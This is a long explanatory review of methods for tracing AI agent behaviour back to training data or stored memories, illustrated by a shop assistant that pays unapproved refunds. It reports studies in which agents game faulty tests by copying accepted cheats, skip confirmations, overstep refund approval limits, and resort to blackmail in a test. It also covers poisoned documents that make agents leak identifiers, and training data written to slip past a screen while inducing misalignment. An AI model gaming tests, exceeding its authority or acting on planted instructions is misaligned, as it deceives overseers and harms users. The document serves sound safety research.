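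In all three training runs, the gradient for the word QZXBT alone, rather than for the whole reply, pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real replies. A target built by placing the word at the start of an otherwise empty reply gave a similarity near or below zero. For the shop's assistant, this suggests scoring the sentence that grants a refund instead of the whole email, and building the target from refunds the assistant granted. A habit spread across a whole reply, such as flattery, may be harder to trace.

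### One application from start to finish

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow field starts to give harmful answers in others. Their main experiment had six steps:

1. They chose a measure. Each model answered 44 questions ten times, and another model scored every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). The misalignment rate was the share of answers that scored below 3.
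2. They collected the inputs, 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on them. The resulting model had a misalignment rate of about 45%.
3. They scored the inputs. For each question, they compared the model's better and worse answers to find the gradient that separates them, which cancels out anything all the answers share, such as being in English. They then compared this gradient with that of each training example, using either EK-FAC or simple gradient similarity.
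4. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores.
5. They fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, 12 times, with different starting values and data orders.
6. They measured again, and the misalignment rate was about 40%.

Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The ranking therefore predicts the effect of removing examples and retraining. It also reflects more than how harmful the advice looks, because removing the examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

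Still, a fall from 45% to 40% leaves most of the misalignment unexplained, because the examples were redundant, like the shop's interchangeable memories. A random 5% of them produced about the same misalignment as the full set, so no small group was necessary.

The scores worked best for the model that produced them, so a vendor cannot count on scores from a smaller model to work as well. EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, which is much faster. Gradients may not be the best basis for scoring. In *Concept Influence* (2026), two methods that represent a trait as a direction in the model's internal activity were better than influence functions at filtering out data that made a Qwen model sycophantic.

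The shop's vendor could follow the same six steps. It would measure how often the assistant pays more than €100 without approval in a fixed set of test emails, and use the conversations and rewards from Thursday's update as the inputs. It would then retrain twice from Wednesday's weights, once without the top-scoring conversations and once with all of them. The second version serves the same purpose as an unedited re-run. Because both versions learn from recorded conversations, the comparison is a fixed-log replay.

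### What the operator has to keep

The methods need different records:

| Method | Main assumption | What the operator must keep, besides the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Training reached a single best setting | The final weights |
| TracIn | Later steps leave an input's effect unchanged | Several checkpoints, the learning rates, and which steps used each input |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature are steady within each segment | A few checkpoints per run and the learning rates |
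| MAGIC | Small changes to the data have smooth effects | The starting state, the exact order of the data and all settings, so that the software can reconstruct every step |

For any of them, the operator also needs the weights from just before the update to check the answer by retraining. If the update used AdamW, the operator should save the optimizer's running averages along with the weights. For reinforcement learning, the log should show which version of the model wrote each reply, what reward the reply earned and where the reward came from. If the log stores only the total of the rewards from thumbs-up ratings and other sources, nobody can later remove one source's reward and keep the rest.

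The log must also contain the full text. Nautiyal's training logs held only hashes, short codes that can be used to check a text but not to recover it, so the reply-by-reply analysis had to use newly generated replies instead of the ones the model had learned from. Nautiyal also had to discard a run that had silently resumed from an old checkpoint and mixed the records of two runs. Comparing the number of replies used in training with the number expected revealed the error.

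Composer can receive an update every five hours, or about 19 updates between Monday morning and Friday morning. To trace its behaviour on Friday back to a conversation on Monday, the operator would need these records for every update in between.

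## Do weight-level attributions hold up when the model is retrained?

Suppose the shop's vendor has scored the 10,000 conversations in Thursday's update, and 200 of them appear to have led the assistant to pay refunds without asking. If the scores are right, retraining without those 200 should produce a lower refund rate than retraining on all 10,000.

The vendor also needs a third version, retrained with 200 randomly chosen conversations missing, in case losing any 200 would have done the same.

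### Scoring a method against many retrained models

A removal test checks one group of inputs. To compare attribution methods with each other, researchers mostly use the linear datamodelling score. In the shop, the vendor would calculate it like this:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the 10,000 conversations.
2. Train several models on each half and average their refund rates.
3. For each half, add up the method's scores for the conversations in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
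4. Rank the halves by predicted and by actual refund rate, and correlate the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. MAGIC's 0.97, mentioned earlier, is the same kind of score, but it comes from removing 1% of the data at a time instead of half.

A good score doesn't guarantee that the removal test will work. A random half of the shop's conversations contains about 100 of the 200 suspects, and nearly always between 86 and 114. If 100 of them teach the habit as well as 200 do, every half produces the habit, and the score contains almost no information about the effect of removing all 200, so the vendor still has to retrain without them to find out.

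### When chance outweighs a conversation

One conversation in 10,000 usually changes a model less than chance does. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data. Suppose the refund rate varies between training runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and leaving out one conversation moves the average by 0.05 points. The earlier formula for the number of re-runs still works if the variance between training runs replaces the p(1 − p) terms:

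n = 7.84 × (3² + 3²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 56,000

The vendor would need about 56,000 training runs with the conversation and as many without it. For a group of conversations that moves the rate by 3 points, 16 runs with the group and 16 without it would be enough.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) concludes that leave-one-out tests are noisy rather than invalid. A method can correctly estimate an input's average effect and still look useless when tested against only a few retrained models. This may partly explain why all nine algorithms in the dattri comparison did about as well as chance on single inputs.

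Noise also lowers the linear datamodelling score, even though the score uses large subsets. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much:

measured score = true score ÷ √(1 + λ ÷ R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset. The noise-to-signal ratio, λ, is the variance between models trained on the same subset, divided by the variance between the subsets' average outcomes. The formula is exact for an ordinary correlation, and the rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. Vary and colleagues measured λ on three tasks, using 8,000 to 12,000 trained models for each. The last two columns are calculated from their formula.

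| Task | λ | Share of the true score with one model per subset | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| Predicting text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

With the usual five models per subset, a method with a true score of 0.5 would therefore get 0.39 on the image task and 0.49 on the question task. A reader could easily mistake this difference for a weakness of the method on images. Within one test, all methods' scores shrink by the same factor, so their ranking should stay the same, but comparisons between papers that trained different numbers of models can be misleading.

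The attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model researchers use to compute them. Averaging the scores over several models reduces this noise. The same method can therefore perform better in one paper than in another only because the researchers averaged over ten models instead of using one.

Vary and colleagues correct for the noise in retraining with only two models per subset. They estimate the noise from the difference between the two models and subtract its contribution from the variance before calculating the correlation. On the image task, this removed much of the error that remained with the usual method of averaging, even with 20 models per subset. A similar calculation reproduces the conventional five-model score with a half to a fifth of the training runs, which makes it easier to compare new results with published ones. They also correct a bias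 caused by using few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a result on the image task as 96 without it.

GPT-2, the largest language model tested, has 124 million weights. The conversion to a rank correlation assumes roughly bell-shaped data. The text task's data fit this assumption least well, but the resulting errors were below 0.006.

### Effects on the spread of outcomes

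So far the target has been an average over training runs. But a conversation could leave the average refund rate at 30% and still change how much the rate varies from run to run. Every update that includes the conversation might produce an assistant that pays without asking 25% to 35% of the time, while without the conversation the rate might be 5% after some updates and 55% after others. A vendor that installs a single model each night should care about this variation.

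Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore try to predict the whole distribution of outcomes. They train a model many times, use an attribution method to estimate how each model would change if an input were missing, and compare the changed set of models with the original set. They can compare the means, the variances or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes of one distribution would have to move to match the other.

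The training example that counts as most influential can depend on the measure. When networks fitted a curve through a few artificial data points, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained networks disagree sharply, and this second point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. With handwritten digits, the researchers used the method to find images whose removal should make training results more consistent without changing the average much, and retraining without those images had that effect.

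They also prove that influence functions can give approximately the right shift even if training doesn't reach a single best setting of the weights. The proof requires long training with a shrinking learning rate and some technical conditions. This answers part of Bae and colleagues' objection. The experiments are very small, though (one predicts the strength of concrete), so the predicted spread may not be right for a language model.

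*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why no single ranking of inputs suits everyone. Removing one input raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points in every training run, while removing another raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. A vendor that trains once will probably gain more by removing the first, while a vendor that trains many times and keeps the best model should remove the second.

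They define influence through a hypothesis test in which an auditor receives a model and has to decide whether its training data included a certain input. The input has no influence if models trained with and without it behave so similarly that the auditor can only guess, and its influence is greater the easier the decision is. They express influence as a number, μ, where the decision is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. If the auditor accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, they detect the difference 26% of the time when μ = 1 and 91% of the time when μ = 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

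Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. F-INE needs only one because it compares gradients with and without the input at many steps of that run, using the steps as substitutes for separate runs. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with answers slanted against Joe Biden to a clean dataset. F-INE placed more than 60% of the slanted examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Its scores varied 64% less on average between three training runs. One slanted example was a short story about Biden's childhood with a faintly cynical ending. F-INE ranked it in the top tenth, and LESS missed it.

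However, this experiment tests whether the method can find examples that the researchers planted. They know that the 50 examples together changed the model, but not how much each one contributed. The experiment also doesn't include retraining without the examples that F-INE ranked highest, which would be the test that matters under their own definition of influence.

### An average model or this one?

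Panda and colleagues criticize older methods for giving inconsistent scores. They trained a digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images. The older methods gave one of the images a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower score when it appeared later.

A score like this is an unreliable estimate of the image's average effect. But the image may really have had a different effect in the two runs. In the one-weight model of the last section, the 10 mattered far more when it came last than when it came first, so a method that gave it the same score in both cases would be wrong about at least one of the two models.

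Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two questions by splitting the error of any prediction:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between training runs

Better attribution can reduce only the first term. The second term comes from randomness in training, so a method given only the data cannot predict it. MAGIC removes the second term by fixing every random choice, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out without a given input.

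On CIFAR-10, with a random 1% of the images removed, MAGIC's predictions for individual test images had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with about 0.25 for the best older methods. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, which were designed to predict the average over training runs but were tested against a single run. Even a perfect prediction of that average would have had a correlation below 1.

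For a single test image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. MAGIC has to repeat the whole calculation for each additional behaviour, while the other two need hardly any more computation, so they become faster for someone who wants to explain thousands of outputs. MAGIC best suits an operator with one changed agent and one behaviour to explain.

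She is also, I would argue on her behalf, asking MAGIC's question.

The owner wants to know why her assistant began to pay without asking, and that assistant came from one training run with one order of conversations. A conversation that adds 1 point to the refund rate on average may have added 20 in that run. The average is the right figure for the vendor to use when choosing kinds of conversation for future updates, because each update will involve new random choices. The vendor could also get that average from MAGIC by averaging its estimates over many runs, but nobody can recover the effect in one run from an average.

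The distinction affects how the vendor should retrain. If it deletes a conversation from the file and shuffles the rest with the same random seed, many of the others will probably change position, and the result is in effect a new training run. To test the explanation of this assistant, the vendor has to keep every other conversation in its original position and give the suspected conversation a weight of zero. That requires the records listed in the last section. Without them, the vendor can test only the average question. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC only on supervised training, in which a model learns from fixed examples, so its accuracy for an assistant trained on customers' reactions is unknown.

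### Inputs that have an effect only together

All these methods score each input, and most predict the effect of a group by adding up the scores. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where this fails badly. They told a model to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, trained on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added lists the original model had written for other users without the instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

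The rate is 72% with both sets of lists and 0% with only one set or neither, so the interaction term used earlier for memories is +72 points here.

The same thing happened with other traits. A model trained only on old-fashioned bird names answered in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time, and 71.9% of the time when the researchers added modern bird names. A model trained on examples of a model gaming its tests gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and 15.7% of the time when they added harmless examples. This rise appeared only under the system prompt used with the test-gaming examples. Under an ordinary prompt, the model behaved about as well as it had before training.

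Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the first set of lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can connect the trait with either, and it tends to be the task. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the trait stays hidden. The added lists show the task without the trait, which makes the name the better predictor. A simple regression model reproduces the general pattern but doesn't explain why a large enough set of the first lists sometimes passed on the trait without the added ones. The language-model experiments used two small models and data the researchers constructed, so they don't show how often this happens by accident.

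The finding means that if the shop's vendor tests a suspicious batch of conversations by training on it alone, the batch can look harmless even though it does harm in the full update. A score calculated on the model trained with everything is more likely to reveal the harm, since the other conversations have already had their effect. In the removal test, taking out the harmless lists would also have stopped the German answers, so a vendor that checked only whether the behaviour went away could blame and delete the wrong data. If its test emails never mentioned Michael, the vendor would not see the German answers at all.

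Reading inputs one at a time has a different weakness. An input's harmless appearance is weak evidence about its effect, at least when someone has chosen it to look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data meant to pass an automated screen and still make a small research model misaligned. The Claude model could practise against the screen and eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

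### Retraining without the data behind a change in values

The largest success so far concerns safety more than character. Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when no training example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples responsible for this in Tulu 3, a public training set of 939,343 examples. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of known unsafe responses, removed the 20% that matched best, and trained three small models on the rest, three times each. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker added an optimised string of text to each request.

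| Model | Trained on everything | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Using gradients to choose which examples to remove also worked better than choosing at random, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. Reddy and colleagues calculated the gradients with a single Qwen model of 0.6 billion weights, so the ranking carried over to other model families. Paulo and colleagues had found that scores worked best for the model that produced them. The two results are compatible, since a ranking from one model can be useful for another without being the best available.

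Most of the successful attacks still succeeded. It is also unclear what the removed examples have in common. They more often included failed attempts to run code and arithmetic told as a story, but Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and say that removing only those examples could test them.

The same paper traces emergent misalignment to insecure code, but with less complete evidence. The researchers took two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They checked whether insecure examples had gradients closer to those answers than matched secure examples did. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. The researchers did not retrain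 either model without the top-scoring examples, and the Qwen result is too weak to identify which individual examples were responsible.

Finding the training examples responsible for a behaviour may not require gradients. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to predict from the training data whether fine-tuning will cause misalignment, and removes the examples that seem responsible. On UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations, models trained on the filtered data usually became less misaligned than those trained on all of it, as measured by multiple-choice questions. The paper also compares the filter with a plain classifier and with training on a random half of the data, which tests whether less training alone would help. The filter did best on three of four models and tied with the classifier on the fourth.

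By contrast, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that filtering works surprisingly poorly for traits a model picks up in supervised fine-tuning. The team studied a version of Gemini that had gone through only that stage of later training. This model was confused about the date, expressed negative emotions and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. In experiments comparing its training with that of Olmo, an open model, the team found small sets of prompts that mattered. Oddly, dropping these prompts from the training data did not remove the date confusion or the blackmail, but keeping them and having a different model write the answers did.

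The likely explanation is that the rest of the data still carried the traits and the new answers taught the model something that counteracted them. If the original answers to those prompts had caused the traits, dropping them should have helped too. Replacing an answer removes one influence and adds another, as replacing a memory does, so a successful replacement doesn't show that the old answer was responsible. Engels and Nanda list several ways traits could survive filtering. The remaining examples may contain forms of the trait too mild for a filter to detect, or a model may absorb its teacher's traits from unrelated text, as happened with the lists of numbers. They still can't say which examples or features of the data are responsible.

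Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the change going away. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same misalignment rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways, and that a measure can count a loss of ability as misalignment. When Paulo and colleagues' model went from 45% to 40%, it might have given slightly fewer bad answers of every kind or stopped giving one kind altogether. Those results are very different for someone who wants to know where a particular value came from, and telling them apart requires comparing the answers by type as well as counting them.

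## If removing a memory removes the behaviour, did the memory create it?

Suppose the investigator deletes Wednesday's note, re-runs Friday 200 times, and finds that unapproved refunds fall from 80% to almost none. The re-runs support the claim that, with the same model, other memories and customer, the assistant would hardly ever have given an unapproved refund without the note. This is a weaker claim than the one the owner may make, that the note taught the assistant to give money away.

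The note could have had this effect in two ways. It might have given the assistant a new disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Or training might have already left the model with a habit of giving way whenever it has an excuse, and the note provided one. In that case, another excuse would have the same effect.

### What each reading predicts

It is more useful to ask how far a behaviour depends on the memory's particular content than whether the model already had the tendency. With the same weights, the released model would always have paid after reading that note, so one could argue that the tendency was there from the start and that a memory never creates anything. That reasoning is too broad, because it also implies that a model reading out train times from a timetable had a disposition to give those times before anyone printed the timetable.

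The argument that the memory created the behaviour is that agents tend to copy their records, whatever the records contain. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that when a new task closely resembles one in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembles the recorded output. If Wednesday's note had told the assistant to offer store credit, it would probably have done so, and nobody would have searched the weights for an existing tendency to offer it.

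A memory may trigger a behaviour rather than create it, because training leaves habits that odd features of a prompt can set off. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that the model Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims about inventions when they were phrased in a style found in its training data. Adding earlier exchanges before the question weakened the habit, even when those exchanges were examples of it. Context can therefore strengthen or weaken a trained habit for reasons that have little to do with the content of that context.

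For the shop's note, the two readings make these predictions:

| Test | If the note created the habit | If the note set off an existing habit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the note | Unapproved refunds stop | They stop until another excuse appears |
| Weaken the note, for example by limiting it to helmets | Only helmet refunds go out unapproved | Other refunds still go out, because the assistant still has an excuse |
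| Swap it for an unrelated excuse, such as a long queue of customers | Unapproved refunds stop | They continue |
| Give the note to a fresh copy of the same model | The copy pays without asking | The copy pays without asking |
| Give the note to a different model | Most models that follow notes pay | Only models with the same habit pay |

The easiest tests are removing the note and giving it to a fresh copy, but neither separates the two readings. The second does show whether the note is enough without the rest of the week. The investigator learns more by trying other kinds of pressure on a fresh copy that has no note. If that copy pays without asking in 2% of ordinary cases but in 60% of cases where a customer claims to be stranded, the model already had the habit without the note.

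Many real cases probably lie in between. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) compared six frontier models with and without memories of harmless work. In one experiment, users had asked the agent to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, and the agent later skipped confirmation and checks on simulated high-stakes tasks. The idea of skipping confirmation came from the memory, but the agent applied it to tasks where it did not belong. An agent can make this mistake either when it writes the memory or when it acts on it. The shop's assistant made it on Wednesday, when writing the memory.

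### Comparing with a neutral memory

Before asking whether a memory's content created a behaviour, the investigator has to show that the content affected the behaviour at all. She can do that by replacing the memory with a harmless one of similar length, as described earlier.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, handled this by comparing three conditions. They wrote 105 workplace scenarios in which an agent has to fill in the settings of a software tool. The agent had no memories of the user, five or six neutral ones, or five or six that revealed a personal trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched the trait-revealing ones in structure, length and level of detail, and none of the memories were relevant to the task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive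 check before merging a large product catalogue.

The researchers ran each condition five times per scenario. In each trial, a fixed rule counted how many of the important settings had moved from their no-memory value to a worse one:

degradation rate = settings that got worse ÷ important settings

drift = degradation rate with biased memories − degradation rate with neutral memories

Across eight models, the rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. The drift, which is the difference between a model's two rates, ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. It was 0.43 for GPT-5.4 (from 0.07 to 0.50), 0.74 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.33 for Llama 3.3 70B.

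The neutral condition also detects changes for the worse that happen by chance, which may account for some of GPT-5.4's 0.07. A careful study of memory needs this condition as well as unedited re-runs, which *ReplayRCA* calls a paired placebo.

Biased memories might also change behaviour because they share words with the tool's settings. For example, a memory about "quick" habits could prompt the agent to pick an option called "quick". To test this, Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios, which kept the trait the same but removed the shared words. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, while GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. Most of the effect in GPT-5.4 therefore depended on the shared words, so the memories acted more like a trigger than like something the agent had learned about the user.

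The rest of the evidence is mixed. Memories about impatience made agents skip checks and memories about thrift made them choose cheaper options, so the content of the memory determined how the agents cut corners. But all eight models also applied a fondness for skimming novels to catalogues, although the memory contained no instruction about them. Dabas and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for personalising their work and rarely penalises them for overdoing it. If so, training made the models ready to apply a preference everywhere, and the memory only determined which preference they applied.

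They also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. Biased memories shifted it in the same direction as explicit orders to be hasty or thrifty, and pushing it back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. This shows how the memories acted, but it favours triggering less than it might seem to, because any instruction a model can follow must work through something the model already has.

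The researchers refined each scenario over four rounds to make the drift as large as possible. The rates therefore measure how susceptible the models are to drift, and ordinary use would probably produce less of it.

### An edited self-description

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, asked whether memories can preserve a change in an agent's behaviour after the cause of the change is removed. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 mini with a self-description, a short text about its character that it reads before each task. In the original text, the instructions were to be careful and open about uncertainty, and in an edited version they were to be concise and decisive. With the edited text in place, the agent handled a series of requests and chose which ones to remember. Tallam then restored the original text and kept the memories.

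A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems from 1 to 7, both for how strongly they showed the edited character and for how well they matched the description then in force:

| Condition | Edited character | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

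Tallam's "hysteresis ratio" is the share of the change that survives the restoration, here (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The memories evidently kept the agent brisk. It is less clear whether the edited description contributed, because the requests themselves called for speed. One was to remember that this team valued momentum over completeness. An agent with the original description might have stored the same requests and become just as brisk. Running the same requests without the edit would have settled this.

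A second, pilot experiment used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, with three random seeds. It replaced the judge with two measures of distance from the answer that the same model gave under the original description. One counts the characters that would have to change. The other, embedding distance, compares the answers' meanings numerically and depends less on their length. The table gives embedding distance and average length in characters:

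| Condition | GPT-4o mini: distance | GPT-4o mini: length | Claude Haiku 4.5: distance | Claude Haiku 4.5: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited description | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited description and memories | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

The hysteresis ratio averaged over tasks was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For character counts, it was above 0.9 for both models. All four results passed the threshold Tallam had set in advance.

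They still can't show that the edit persisted in memory. The "memories" were 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had written beforehand, and they were the same whether or not anyone had edited the description. The restored agent therefore read the original description plus those 50 items, just as it would have without the edit. In effect, the pilot tested a neutral memory and found that irrelevant text changed the answers about as much as rewriting the agent's character did. The agents' answers also became brief, like the items.

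Tallam got the zeros in the first row by comparing each answer with itself. The pilot therefore has no measure of how much answers vary between runs when no memory is removed, so some of the 0.149 may be chance.

Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot distinguish the effects of memory from those of a general sensitivity to context, and has planned a larger study of 2,700 answers. It adds one condition that restores the description and clears the memories, and another that replaces the memories with filler of the same length.

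Tallam warns in the plan that one of its preregistered measures will indicate success whatever the memories do. The measure divides the distance after restoring and clearing by the distance after the edit alone, and a result below 1 counts as success. The companies that serve these models keep nothing between calls, so once Tallam restores the description and clears the memories, the model receives exactly the same input as the control. The distance must then be zero or close to it, which puts the ratio below 1. Tallam keeps the measure for continuity but relies on comparing the restored agent with and without its memories. That comparison is also a ratio with a denominator near zero, so a simple difference would be easier to interpret.

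The same logic applies to the shop. If the weights and instructions have not changed, emptying the assistant's memory must restore the behaviour it had at release, apart from random variation. Seeing this happen confirms that the memory was empty, but doesn't show where the disposition came from.

### Failing from a history and failing from the start

*Before the Fall* (2026) puts the fresh start to better use. It restores an agent partway through a failed run and compares two probabilities:

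Δ = P(failure | history so far) − P(failure | fresh start)

The aim is to find what the paper calls a minimal failing prefix, the shortest stretch of history from which the agent fails much more often than it does from the beginning. If the agent fails just as often from the beginning, the history did not cause the failures. The tests used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds, email and stock.

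Of 25 naturally occurring failures, 13 depended on the history, 5 were likely from the start, and 7 were unstable, meaning repeated runs gave no clear answer. The researchers also tampered mildly with agents' evidence, memory or tool inputs and examined 50 of the resulting runs. Only 7 of those depended on the history, while 20 were likely from the start and 23 were unstable.

Someone had tampered with all 50 of those runs, so an investigator who found the altered memory in the log could easily have blamed it for the failure. But in 20 of them, the agent would probably have failed without the tampering.

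A failure that is likely from the start points to the model or its initial instructions. A failure that becomes likely only later may still have the same source. A high Δ shows that the history raised the chance of failure, but the history could have done so either by teaching the agent something or by exposing a weakness that an easy start had hidden.

### Cheating after seeing a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments relevant to this question, 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that varied the history and kept the weights fixed. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty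 test pass anyway.

7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those who saw a cheat there that the system had labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations for the cheating, which roughly match the two readings here. The record may have taught the agents how to cheat, since it contained working code that passed an otherwise impossible test. Or the agents may already have been able to cheat, and the label acted as permission.

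Several results support the view that the memory gives agents permission to cheat. Vaid gave lone agents a single sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, with no example of cheating, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, cheating rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail. They had no cheat to copy, so they evidently already knew how. When agents saw the same cheat with an added line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

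That 68% is also the best evidence for the other side. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was no longer approved in the record, so the example must have partly caused their behaviour.

Adding more examples helps less in separating the explanations than one might hope:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
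| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat was enough to produce most of the effect. This is consistent with the memory triggering the behaviour, but also with the agent learning it from a single example.

The comparison between models is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same kind of record and never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, so it had understood the problem. If the record were enough to create the habit in any capable model, this one should have acquired it too. The difference must come from the models themselves, and Vaid suggests alignment training may be part of the cause.

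The habit also carried over to new tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on, in the same conversation, to a second problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each condition, that seven-point gap could easily be chance.

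So the habit stayed mostly in the conversation, and little or none of it carried over through the notes. The weights had not changed, and an agent without that conversation behaved much as it would have otherwise. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects. This gives the shop a reason to restore whole sessions where they exist, because a test that gives a fresh copy only the notes could miss the conversation's effect.

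### When the model takes the blame

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame the model for something a memory caused. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that operators may then retrain the model when they should have isolated the memory. The bad memory can still affect the retrained model.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, built cases of this kind. Three agents prepared reports from a shared store of documents, under rules that barred customer or patient identifiers. The researchers added a document to the store that looked like company policy and led the agents to include the identifiers. They then tested whether the three log-reading methods from Who&When, the benchmark described earlier, attributed 64 of the resulting failures to the memory or to the model.

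One method attributed all 64 cases to the model. Another split them evenly between two causes, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's abstract reports only the first result, as though it held for attribution in general. The paper also compares its scores with the benchmark's 53.5%, which means little because that figure is for naming the right agent in a team, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports.

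Ahad and colleagues had planted the document, but that didn't prove it had an effect. To establish the true cause, they ran each case with and without the document, keeping the same 90 ordinary documents in the store, and subtracted the violation rate without it from the rate with it. They excluded 5 of the 70 cases, where the difference was zero because the model included the identifier even without the document. Over the other 65, the average difference was 0.69 for the main model, gpt-oss-20b.

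That average is somewhat inflated because the sample includes only cases where gpt-oss-20b showed an effect. But four other models, which were not used to select the cases, averaged 0.51 to 0.64 on them, so the documents clearly made a difference overall.

Results for individual cases are less certain. For the main model, the difference in each case was one third, two thirds or one, depending on how many of the three agents changed. In 26% of cases only one changed, which could happen by chance. The outcome measure is also uncertain. A plain text search found violations in 19% of outputs, and adding a language model's judgement raised the figure to 88%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed an identifier without naming it. If the language model flagged violations too readily, some of the 64 failures may not have been failures.

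Even so, these results are stronger evidence that the memory created the behaviour than most of the studies above. Five models put customer or patient identifiers into reports because they followed instructions in a document, and the document determined which identifier they used. Training contributed a general willingness to follow company policy, which their users presumably want.

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, since either could produce the same outputs. The proof holds only if the auditor never changes the memory. Their own remedy is to remove documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and re-run the agents until the violation stops. This method found the planted document in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones, though it met their targets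 only after six rounds of adjustments.

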